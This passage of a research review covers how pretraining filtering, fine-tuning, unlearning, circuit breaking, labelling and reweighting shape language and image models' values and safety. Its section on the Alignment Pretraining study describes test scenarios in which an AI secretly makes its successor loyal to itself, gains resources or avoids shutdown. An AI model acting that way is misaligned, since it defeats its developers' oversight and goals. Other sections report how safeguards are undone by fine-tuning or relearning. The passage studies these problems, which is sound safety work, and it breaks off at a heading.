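In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on example answers can quickly change the opinions a model expresses. They fine-tuned the same base models on either WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a set of AI-written instructions and answers. On value-laden topics, 72% of the WildChat examples they sampled were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples supported the position in question. After training on WildChat, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and nearly all of that change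 happened in the first 9% of training. The Alpaca version became 15 points more likely to express support.

Later preference training on two popular datasets changed these opinions very little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets expressed similar values and differed mostly in style. When they wrote new pairs of answers that took opposite sides, DPO could change the models' opinions substantially. Their results show that fine-tuning can override a base model's opinions on the topics they tested, but they can't show where those opinions came from because the pretraining data wasn't varied.

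How well fine-tuning works may depend on whether it covers the topic. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 11 mixtures, from 0% to 100% of one group's answers, and measured agreement with that group:

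agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and second group's majority answer. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model gives the Democratic majority answer on 85 questions and the Republican one on 15, its agreement score is 0.85, so it has exaggerated the imbalance. All the models did this on questions covered in training, though less when they reasoned before answering. On questions not covered in training, their answers shifted in the same direction, but by less.

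An imbalance was sometimes hard to undo. More fine-tuning on a balanced set of answers made a slanted model neutral again, but DPO on a balanced set left it almost as slanted as before. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not make the most slanted models neutral with any mixture of answers. Liu and colleagues created the imbalance in post-training, so it is unclear whether models exaggerate an imbalance in pretraining data in the same way.

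In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers tested much larger models. They gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), without the later training stages. These models behaved much like the released ones on a range of safety tests, so the later stages seem to add little to those results. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning.

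Removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly, according to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* One possible reason is that the remaining examples also carry the trait, but less visibly. Liu and colleagues found that a small model trained on a slanted model's answers to ordinary tasks picked up the slant, although none of the tasks explicitly asked for an opinion.

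### Removing text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, directly tested how excluding text about AI from pretraining affects a model's choices. Much of what people write about AI, including science fiction and research on AI safety, describes systems that deceive or escape their makers. A model trained on such text and then told it is an AI might behave like the systems described. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing goals that conflict with what developers or users want.

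They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens:

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text, including whatever it said about AI.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. This took out 9.3% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining, and the researchers repeated some of the remaining text to make up the difference.
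- A third model learned from the unfiltered text plus AI-written documents in which AI systems behave badly. These made up about 1% of its training text.
- A fourth learned from the unfiltered text plus a similar amount of AI-written documents in which AI systems behave well.

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned action always has some practical benefit, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

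Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, blog posts and similar sources. The added documents described AI systems in the same kinds of situation, with about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad examples for each question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks. The researchers wrote no documents for these, so that they could test whether any effect extended to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

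| Training text | Articles, base model | Textbooks, base model | Articles, after post-training | Textbooks, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Among the base models, removing text about AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Adding good examples reduced it much further on both sets. Adding bad examples raised it by 6 points on the article questions but made no difference on the textbook questions.

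Here leaving text out did change a model's choices in the intended direction. The filtered model averaged 48% on general tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one.

### After post-training

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO, which included some examples about safety. The filtered model's advantage on the article questions shrank from 14 points to 4, because post-training improved the unfiltered model's results but left the filtered model's unchanged. The advantage also depended on the instructions, and was 10 points when the models were told "You are an AI assistant".

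Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples made the most misaligned choices as a base model but fewer than either the unfiltered or the filtered model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to correct, which is also how Li and colleagues explained their 4chan result. The documents with bad examples also explained why the AI in them had rejected the aligned action, so the model's training data covered both options.

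That explanation must be incomplete, because the result depended on when the model saw the bad examples. The researchers also trained versions that saw them only near the end of pretraining.

| Bad examples added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 51% | 27% |
| In the last 9% | 67% | 45% |
| In the last 1% | 73% | 46% |

The late versions saw only about a tenth as many tokens of bad examples, yet they made more misaligned choices at both stages. After post-training, they were also worse than the unfiltered model, at 35%. Perhaps bad examples make bad behaviour easier to correct only if a model sees many of them early. The first version may also have been unusual. Its rate of misaligned choices fell sharply early in the last tenth of pretraining, though the share of bad examples in its training text had not changed, and the researchers have no explanation.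 They trained each version only once, so they can't rule out chance.

Post-training raised the rate for the model with good examples from 9% to 13%. The researchers suspect that their safety examples matched the test poorly, because most of those examples involve users asking for dangerous or toxic content, while the test concerns AI systems that deceive people or seek power.

### Limits of the two-option questions

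A model that guesses would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered base model's 45% is close to chance. Small models also often favour an option because of its position. The researchers therefore asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that chooses only by position scores exactly 50%.

With this correction, answers chosen by position pull a model's average toward 50%. Suppose a model chooses by position on half the questions and responds to the content on the rest, where it picks the misaligned action 30% of the time. Its average is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40%. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias of the models tested, so some of the improvement from filtering may have come from the filtered model paying more attention to the content rather than having better values.

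The evidence for the large effect of the good examples has a different weakness, which is that the researchers wrote the documents to match the article questions. The model had in effect read thousands of accounts of an AI facing each situation and making the right choice. The textbook questions are a fairer test, but the same model wrote both sets of questions, and both cover the same field. When the researchers instead added stories about kind and reliable AI characters, the stories helped far less. The researchers think the close match between the documents and the questions may be the main reason.

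Other tests suggest that the changes were narrow. On a personality questionnaire, the base models differed little in broad traits such as agreeableness, but the filtered model gave more answers that suggested manipulative, narcissistic or callous traits than the unfiltered one. The researchers think it had learned little about how an AI should behave and so answered closer to chance. Post-training removed most of the differences in these darker traits. Adding good examples also did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

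The questions also don't separate the three ways a norm can affect a model. A base model told that it is an AI predicts what an AI would do, so its answer partly reflects knowledge of how people describe AI systems. Choosing a multiple-choice answer is different from acting, and the researchers say their models were too weak for realistic tests with tools and long tasks.

### Moral dilemmas

A more general test would be to give the same everyday moral questions to two models that differ only in whether some category of text was left out of training. Existing benchmarks could supply the questions. ETHICS covers judgements about justice, duties, virtues and ordinary right and wrong. In "moral scenarios", one of the 57 subjects in MMLU, each question describes two actions, and the model has to identify which of them most people would consider clearly wrong.

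We can learn little about this from the filtering experiments described so far. Fan and colleagues, Tice and colleagues, and *Deep Ignorance* all report MMLU mainly as a single score. If each subject counts equally, a fall of 20 points on moral scenarios would lower that score by only 0.35 points, which is not easily distinguished from noise.

These tests would still mostly measure knowledge and judgement. A model can get a perfect score on moral scenarios by predicting what most Americans would say, and then act differently when it has a task to complete.

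### Models trained only on old text

Training models only on historical text is the closest thing to a direct test of how leaving data out affects moral judgement. Developers exclude everything written after a certain date, which removes a century or more of moral argument along with the news and science.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1930, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. Each model had to complete the sentences with a judgement and a reason.

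The models gave opposite answers on 10 of the 12. Talkie's answers were that the death penalty for murder and hitting a misbehaving child are justifiable, and that interracial marriages would be unhappy. The other subjects included contraception, abortion, same-sex relations and women in high political office.

Several things besides the training text could have contributed to this large difference. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects, so the models would probably agree more often on a random set of moral questions. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, and the researchers then forced it to choose. GPT-5.5 also differs from Talkie in its design and post-training. Talkie's developers have released a model of the same design trained on modern web text, which would make a much better comparison, but Yakura and colleagues did not use it.

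Talkie's answers also don't necessarily represent what people thought in 1930. The researchers compared eight of them with the oldest available Gallup polls, which date from 1936 to 1969, and five matched the majority view. Surviving text over-represents people who could write and get published. For example, nearly 98% of the text in the corpus that Luo and colleagues built for their 1913 model comes from books in Harvard's library.

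Modern values can also get into a model meant to exclude them. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie correctly names the US president of 1936, despite its 1930 cutoff, and warn that post-training with feedback from a modern AI brings in modern habits. To avoid this, they fine-tuned their own model only on answers built from the words of passages written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the". If modern influence also affects Talkie's moral answers, a version shaped only by its pretraining text might differ even more from GPT-5.5.

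The volunteers in Yakura and colleagues' experiment could also question Talkie freely. They often pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but made unequal judgements about particular groups, as many people did in 1930. Testing a model's moral principles is therefore not enough, because it can state a norm correctly and still fail to apply it.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a Polish project, describes small models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Two of them were given a phrase of the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia", and continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic report with made-up statistics, first claiming 700,000 foreign Jews and a few lines later only 82,000 Jews in the whole province. Given a neutral opening, the larger model wrote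 a birth notice. These are single samples, so they show that the models can reproduce the prejudice but not how often they do.

Developers who use only free text are in a similar but milder position, because their corpora mix old books with modern official and technical writing. Old attitudes seem most likely to survive on subjects the modern writing rarely discusses, such as manners, so a test limited to well-known controversies could miss them.

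## Filtering compared with other ways of making models safe

A developer who wants a safer model can remove harmful text before pretraining, change what the model learns from that text, or correct the model afterwards. In comparisons of matched models, filtering has usually kept particular facts out of a model for longer than unlearning has. Filtering has done little to make models refuse harmful requests, and in one experiment, a model trained only on safe text complied with more of these requests than a model trained on all the text.

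### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training happens after pretraining. Developers collect harmful requests, write a refusal for each, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. Many then use preference training to make refusals more likely than compliant answers. This takes much less computation than pretraining, and developers can repeat it whenever they find a new problem.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests still knows how to carry them out. Sam and colleagues cite earlier findings that such training often changes only the first few tokens of a response. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the refusals. *Safety Pretraining* reports on a model with 1.7 billion parameters that went through ordinary pretraining, refusal training and then fine-tuning on school maths problems. After the maths fine-tuning, it complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, nearly four times the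 rate before.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model already has. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which developers choose some text to forget and some to keep, then fine-tune the model to get worse at predicting the text to forget while predicting the text to keep as well as before. A widely used variant, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model's activations to move towards a random direction when it processes text on the unwanted subject and to stay where they were when it processes other text.

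Unlearning methods often damage other abilities, and they tend to suppress traces of the unwanted text without removing its influence from the parameters. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly models regain removed knowledge. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology, until it predicted biology articles as well as a model from which biology had not been removed. The model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, needed 13 million tokens of biology, while a model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million.

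A low score right after unlearning can be misleading, because the model may relearn the subject quickly. Glarou and Jaggi applied the unlearning method RMU to a 1.03-billion-parameter model that they had already trained on text with most of the medicine removed. At first, this model seemed to know even less medicine than one in which they had suppressed the subject throughout pretraining. Its loss on correct medical answers was 4.69 above that of an unfiltered model, compared with 4.09 for the suppressed model. But it caught up with the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers after 150,000 tokens of further training, only slightly more than the 100,000 needed after filtering alone and far fewer than the suppressed model needed.

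### Filtering and circuit breaking on the same models

*Deep Ignorance* compares its filters with circuit breaking, another method that works on activations. Researchers train small add-on components to make the model's activations on hazardous text perpendicular to their original direction, while leaving its activations on ordinary text unchanged. This should disrupt the model's processing of the hazardous subject.

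Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking lowered models' scores on hazardous biology about equally. Circuit breaking lowered them slightly more on multiple-choice questions, and filtering slightly more on fill-in questions. But fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly brought back the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, while it had no such effect on the filtered models.

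Circuit breaking, unlike filtering, made models less likely to answer correctly even when the researchers put the missing facts in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also protected it against prompts containing 16 sample questions and answers, which had raised the score of the model with filtering alone. The combination gave the best protection overall, but it still failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the subject and then put the facts in the prompt.

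A company that wanted to give vetted biologists a model connected to sensitive papers would therefore have to leave circuit breaking out of that version.

### Rewriting, refusing and labelling during pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* tests keeping much of the harmful material but changing its form. The researchers first scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, using two models. One was a small classifier that they fine-tuned on 10,000 pages labelled by a GPT-4 model (the paper elsewhere calls these labels expert annotations). The other was a 7-billion-parameter model that followed written scoring instructions. They gave each page the higher of its two scores so that fewer harmful pages would be missed.

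The language model Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3. The new versions were meant to keep the facts and explain the dangers. They came in a dozen formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, and totaled about 100 billion tokens. One original page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynching was connected to racism. The excerpt in the paper doesn't mention the city, the year or the number of victims, so rewriting can lose facts too.

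The researchers turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. They then rewrote those dialogues as educational articles, which they call moral education.

In the last step, labelling, the researchers inserted a special marker at random positions in harmful pages, amounting to 5% of the text. A model that learns to predict the marker also learns which text tends to surround it. The researchers used these predictions in a search procedure called SafeBeam, which keeps several possible continuations as the model writes. At each step, it discards the half that are most likely to lead to the marker, according to the model's predictions.

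The researchers added these steps one after another. After pretraining, each model in the table had the same kind of refusal training and then the maths fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
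| Markers added, with SafeBeam | about 8% |

Filtering is the only step that the researchers tested by itself. The other steps might have produced different reductions in another order, and the table doesn't show what refusals or moral lessons would achieve without the rewritten pages. The final reduction also depends on SafeBeam, which anyone running a downloaded copy of the model could leave out.

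Adding the markers only during fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, worked much less well, with a rate of about 30%. This supports the researchers' view that a model should be trained on such markers early. But Llama had already received its own safety training, so some of the earlier gains may come from imitating a well-behaved chatbot.

General abilities stayed about the same. The new models were at least as helpful as the ordinary one on harmless requests that look harmful, though the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in unnecessary refusals.

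Rewriting takes a lot of computation. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. Generating 100 billion tokens of rewritten text with an 8-billion-parameter model would take 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens takes 6.1 × 10²¹, so rewriting would add about a quarter to the computation used for training. The share would be much smaller if the model being trained were larger, and developers can reuse the rewritten text.

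Adding examples of good conduct to pretraining resembles moral education. Tice and colleagues did this with AI-written examples, which lowered a base model's rate of misaligned choices to 9% on questions that matched the examples.

### Did filtering make the models less safe?

*Safety Pretraining* explains the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% by saying that a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, the base model trained only on safe pages was also the least safe, but the other models had all received extra lessons about harm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

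*Deep Ignorance* retested the earlier models and found that filtering helped slightly against fine-tuning but not against examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking protected both the filtered and the unfiltered model. Training them to go along with harmful requests but give useless instructions did not help much. Together, these results are good evidence that filtering does not make a small model refuse harmful requests, but weaker evidence that it makes one more compliant.

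### Labels compared with plain filtering

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier, simpler form of labelling called conditional training. The researchers used a classifier to score each sentence of the training text, then placed a "good" marker before sentences with acceptable scores and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learned from all the text, and the researchers had it generate new text starting from the "good" marker. For comparison, they trained other models without the lowest-scoring documents, repeating the remaining ones to keep the amount of training equal.

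The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The classifier gave text from the ordinary model an average toxicity probability of 0.0141 and text from the conditionally trained model 0.0011, a reduction of over 90%. The same classifier had labelled the training text, so a human reader might see a smaller improvement.

Filtering also ranked first or second at reducing each of the three things the researchers tried to prevent, which were toxic text, personal information and badly formatted code. But for personal information and code, it harmed the model's general ability more than any other method they tried. Conditional training gave the best balance overall, presumably because the model could still learn grammar and facts from sentences marked "bad".

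Korbak and colleagues also tested the effect of adding the markers only for the last half or the last tenth of training. On personal information, where lower scores are better, they report 0.0013 for markers throughout, 0.0018 for the last half and 0.0023 for the last tenth. Using the markers throughout also helped against an automated attacker that kept improving its prompts. After ten rounds, the model trained this way did about as badly as the late-trained one had after one round. Neither was secure, since the attacks were still getting more successful when the experiment ended.

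Labelling leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model and attaches it to a marker, so anyone who controls how the model runs could bring the behaviour out by starting the model from the "bad" marker.

### When to introduce harmful material

Sam and colleagues tested whether to introduce rewritten harmful material at the start of pretraining or only after some training on safe text. With ordinary text generation, introducing it after 20% or 60% of pretraining produced the safest base and chat models. After maths fine-tuning, 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, introducing the material from the start was usually better, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant. But SafeBeam resisted automatically generated attack strings better in models that received the material later.

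The researchers suggest that a model may absorb lessons about harm more deeply once it has learned language and general facts. A model that starts on the rewritten text earlier also sees more of it, so the experiment changes both the timing and the amount. Safety didn't simply rise with the amount, which suggests timing matters too.

The same experiment shows a possible drawback of training only on safe pages. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model trained on the rewritten material from the start answered 12.7% of questions correctly, while the one trained without it answered 6.0%. Their averages over seven tests were much closer, at 37.2% and 36.1%. The rewritten pages may contain facts that the safe pages lacked, though the two models also differed in how much AI-written text they were trained on.

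Timing affects filtering and knowledge removal differently. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works much better if it starts at the beginning of training. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medical knowledge, models took longer to relearn it if the suppression started later in training. In a model with 521 million parameters, however, suppression from the start kept about 85% of that resistance to relearning and did less damage to knowledge of biology and to general knowledge.

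### Penalising toxic tokens

Coalson and colleagues developed their penalty on toxic tokens after an attempt at better filtering failed. To filter the data, they used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more. They scored every example by how strongly it encouraged toxic output, removed the highest-scoring examples, and trained a new model with 160 million parameters on the rest.

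Removing up to a tenth of the examples lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by a third, but perplexity rose by 21% and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13%. Many documents scored high because of punctuation and common words such as "the". Models could also still learn toxicity from the remaining text.

The researchers therefore scored individual tokens. For each one, they subtracted its influence on harmless output from its influence on toxic output, which cancels out most of the contribution of common words. They selected up to 2% of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of the worst ones, and trained the model to minimise

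loss = −Σ log *p*(ordinary token) + λ Σ log *p*(toxic token)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, and λ, set to 1, is the strength of the penalty. The first sum is the normal training loss. The second falls as the model gives toxic tokens less probability. If *p* for a toxic token falls from 0.1 to 0.01, its contribution to the loss falls from −2.3 to −4.6.

Adding preference training after the penalty lowered toxicity further. Finding the tokens is the slowest step. Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor. A smaller model and faster arithmetic reduce that to 7.5 hours, which scales to about 7,500 hours for a trillion tokens.

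### Confining knowledge to removable parts

When a filter misses an unwanted document, the model learns from it. Shilov and colleagues tried to make these mistakes less harmful by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In each layer of their Wikipedia model, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons.

Training on an article labelled as biology changes only the reserved parameters. The researchers switch these parameters off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. All remaining text trains the whole network normally. After pretraining, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

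Biology text that the classifier missed falls into the last group, but much of what the model learns from it still ends up in the reserved parameters. Those parameters already respond to biology by then, so training on more biology text mostly changes them.

The researchers measured this effect by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing its knowledge of Spanish. In one test, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% as many. A filter that missed the same stories would have let the model learn from all 144 million.

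In tests on Wikipedia, the model without its reserved part needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment, but it had kept more knowledge of the last three subjects. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5–6%. However, the researchers used tiny models and measured only how well those models predicted text. They expect a model treated this way to use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, as filtered models do.

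*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. It reports the Anthropic and AE Studio experiments, in which each subject has its own removable group of neurons, or module. The developer can switch a module on for users with a legitimate need. A developer who wanted to offer every combination of four sensitive subjects would have to pretrain 2⁴ = 16 models with filtering, but only one with modules. The modular models also resisted relearning better than models that had been through unlearning. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary and has not used the method in any production model.

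Like suppression, removable modules, penalties and labels are no use for text that the developer isn't allowed to train on.

### Harmful material inside harmless tasks

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested whether nine post-trained models would detect harmful text supplied with a harmless request. They had an uncensored model write harmful texts in ten categories and kept 1,357 that an automatic moderation system flagged. They then asked the post-trained models to carry out nine ordinary tasks with each text, such as translating, summarising or explaining it.

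Translation produced harmful output in 51% of cases, averaged over the models. Llama 3 produced harmful output least often, in an average of 0.2 of the nine tasks per text, compared with 3.9 for Qwen3. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest models in the test, also produced harmful output often.

A translation of a harmful text is harmful almost by definition, so the 51% mostly measures how often models did the task. Chu and colleagues regard doing it as a failure, and they cite a professional code that requires human translators to refuse material that could harm the public. But a content moderator or a war crimes investigator may need such a translation, and the models could not tell from the tasks who was asking.

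When Chu and colleagues told the models to check the material for safety, harmful output fell substantially. The models could evidently recognise much of the harm but didn't check for it unless told to. Separate moderation systems weren't a reliable backup. The researchers tested four, and each one's detection rate fell by at least 25 percentage points when the harmful text was mixed with longer harmless text.

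Chu and colleagues didn't compare models with different pretraining data, but filtering seems unlikely to help here, since the user supplies the material that was filtered out. It could make matters worse, because models are worse at recognising toxic text when they have seen less of it in training.

### Which method suits which problem

The strongest argument for filtering is that later training can bring back what post-training has hidden. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. However, filtering doesn't guarantee protection against this. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* reports that a filtered model can learn at quite different speeds depending on how its parameters are scaled, even when the same text is left out.

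The main argument for post-training is that it can show a model how to respond to a harmful request, which removing text can't do. Developers can also revise post-training after release, whereas filtering can't remove a newly discovered hazard from an existing model. *Pristine Models* (2026), a study of image generators, found that removing concepts after training damaged useful knowledge, but it still expects developers to need such methods for restrictions that arise later.

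To keep a model from knowing specific hazardous facts, especially an open-weight model, the evidence favours filtering combined with circuit breaking or a similar method. To shape how a model behaves, it favours keeping text about harm in the training data, in a form that explains the harm, and then training the model to refuse. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, so the drawbacks and failures in the table could differ in the leading models, which are larger.

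| Method | What it changes | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Which text the model learns from | Loss of harmless text on nearby subjects; a new pretraining run for every change | Documents slip through; users supply the missing facts; the model doesn't learn to refuse |
| Refusal training | How the model answers harmful requests | Example refusals; some unnecessary refusals | Further fine-tuning, even on harmless text, weakens it |
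| Unlearning and circuit breaking | How the model processes a subject it has learned | Damage to related knowledge | A little further training restores the subject |
| Rewriting with context | The form in which the model meets harmful material | Generating billions of tokens | Rewritten text can lose facts |
| Labelling during pretraining | Which text the model associates with a warning marker | Scoring the whole corpus | Users can ignore the marker or ask for the unwanted kind of text |
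| Examples of good conduct | What the model expects an AI system to do | Writing large numbers of documents | The effect may not reach situations unlike the examples |
| Penalising unwanted text | How probable the model considers that text | Finding the text; worse prediction of ordinary text | The model can still represent the subject, and enough training restores it |
| Removable modules | Where in the network the model stores a subject | About 5–6% slower learning in one small test | Users supply the missing facts; nobody has shown that it works in large models |

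## Evidence from released models, image generators and biology models

Most of the experiments described so far used small models that researchers built for the purpose. Released models are larger, but developers rarely publish a matching version trained on unfiltered data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a released model's behaviour comes from what its developer left out. Image generators and biology models provide some of the better evidence. In both, filtering weakened the targeted ability while sparing most others, but later training reversed some or nearly all of the effect.

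### What developers disclose

Developers commonly filter data before pretraining. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) give Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples of released models trained this way. Stranisci and Hardmeier found in their review that developers' reports often contain little information about the filters.

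Even a detailed report may not show how filtering the training data affected a model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures describe the finished model, which went through four weeks of large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining. Reflection removed pornographic and similar text before pretraining, but we can't tell from the refusal rate whether Beam would refuse more or fewer requests if the company had kept that text.

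To find out, Reflection would have to pretrain a second Beam on unfiltered text. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. At about 6 operations per parameter per token, a second run would take 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly 550 times as many as one of the 1.7-billion-parameter models in *Safety Pretraining* needed, which helps explain why most controlled comparisons use small models.

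Products built around a model add further safeguards. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an image generator whose training data was filtered to remove sexual and violent images. ChatGPT may also refuse to pass on a request, or rewrite it first. Other software checks requests against blocklists and classifiers, and another classifier can block the finished picture. A user who asks for a gory picture and doesn't get one can't tell which of these measures was responsible.

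Released models differ in more than their training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the data's effect. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, gave the same prompts to 17 open-weight image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Developers may have filtered their training data less, but newer models are also better at drawing what users request, and companies differ in what they try to prevent. Because the developers' datasets are mostly secret and their training methods differ, the researchers trained their own models to measure the effect of the data.

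### How filtering DALL·E 2 affected pictures of women

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, from 2022, is an early and unusually frank account of a filter's side effects. OpenAI trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images, then removed the images they flagged from a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all harmful images because it judged that teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules.

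To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the filtered collection and the other on the unfiltered one. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and violent material, but it was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than of women, while the filtered version produced almost only men.

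OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggests two causes, which the word counts can't distinguish: the original collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may also have been biased.

The overall change was modest, as it was with the word lists and toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested on text. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined uses to 86/(86 + 94), or 47.8%. This doesn't obviously explain why the model showed almost no female chief executives. The filters may have removed an especially large share of some kinds of picture, or the model may have amplified a small imbalance.

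OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered collections, to estimate which collection an image came from. The weight of an image is

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image that the classifier considers 80% likely to come from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

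OpenAI illustrates the aim with a collection that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, dogs fall from 1/2 of the collection to 1/3. An ideal classifier would therefore give each dog a weight of (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5 and each cat a weight of (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

If the classifier learned exactly which images the filter removes, it would rate every surviving image as equally typical of the unfiltered collection, and all the weights would be the same. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could recognise only broad categories.

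After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values. A filtered GLIDE model fine-tuned with the new weights also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed bias. But reweighting only makes the surviving pictures count for more, so it can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed entirely. It also aims to restore the original collection's biases rather than correct them.

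The two GLIDE models are good evidence that filtering caused the added bias, because they differed only in their training data. OpenAI did not publish an unfiltered DALL·E 2 or say how many pictures of chief executives it counted, so the size of the effect in the released product is unknown.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images. It reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women, but gives no figures. In an early trial, most of the people in DALL·E 3's pictures were white, young and female. The trial can't show whether the looser filters caused this, because users chose the subjects and ChatGPT helped write the prompts.

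A different exclusion, the removal of near-identical images, worked with no apparent harm. Some of OpenAI's earlier models occasionally reproduced training images, nearly always simple graphics with many near-copies in the data. OpenAI removed the near-copies, which made up almost a quarter of the data, and trained matching models with and without them. Human judges slightly preferred pictures from the model trained without them. OpenAI found no reproduced images in tests with 50,000 prompts. As with republished news articles, removing data does little harm when similar data remains.

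### How much unsafe data makes an image generator unsafe?

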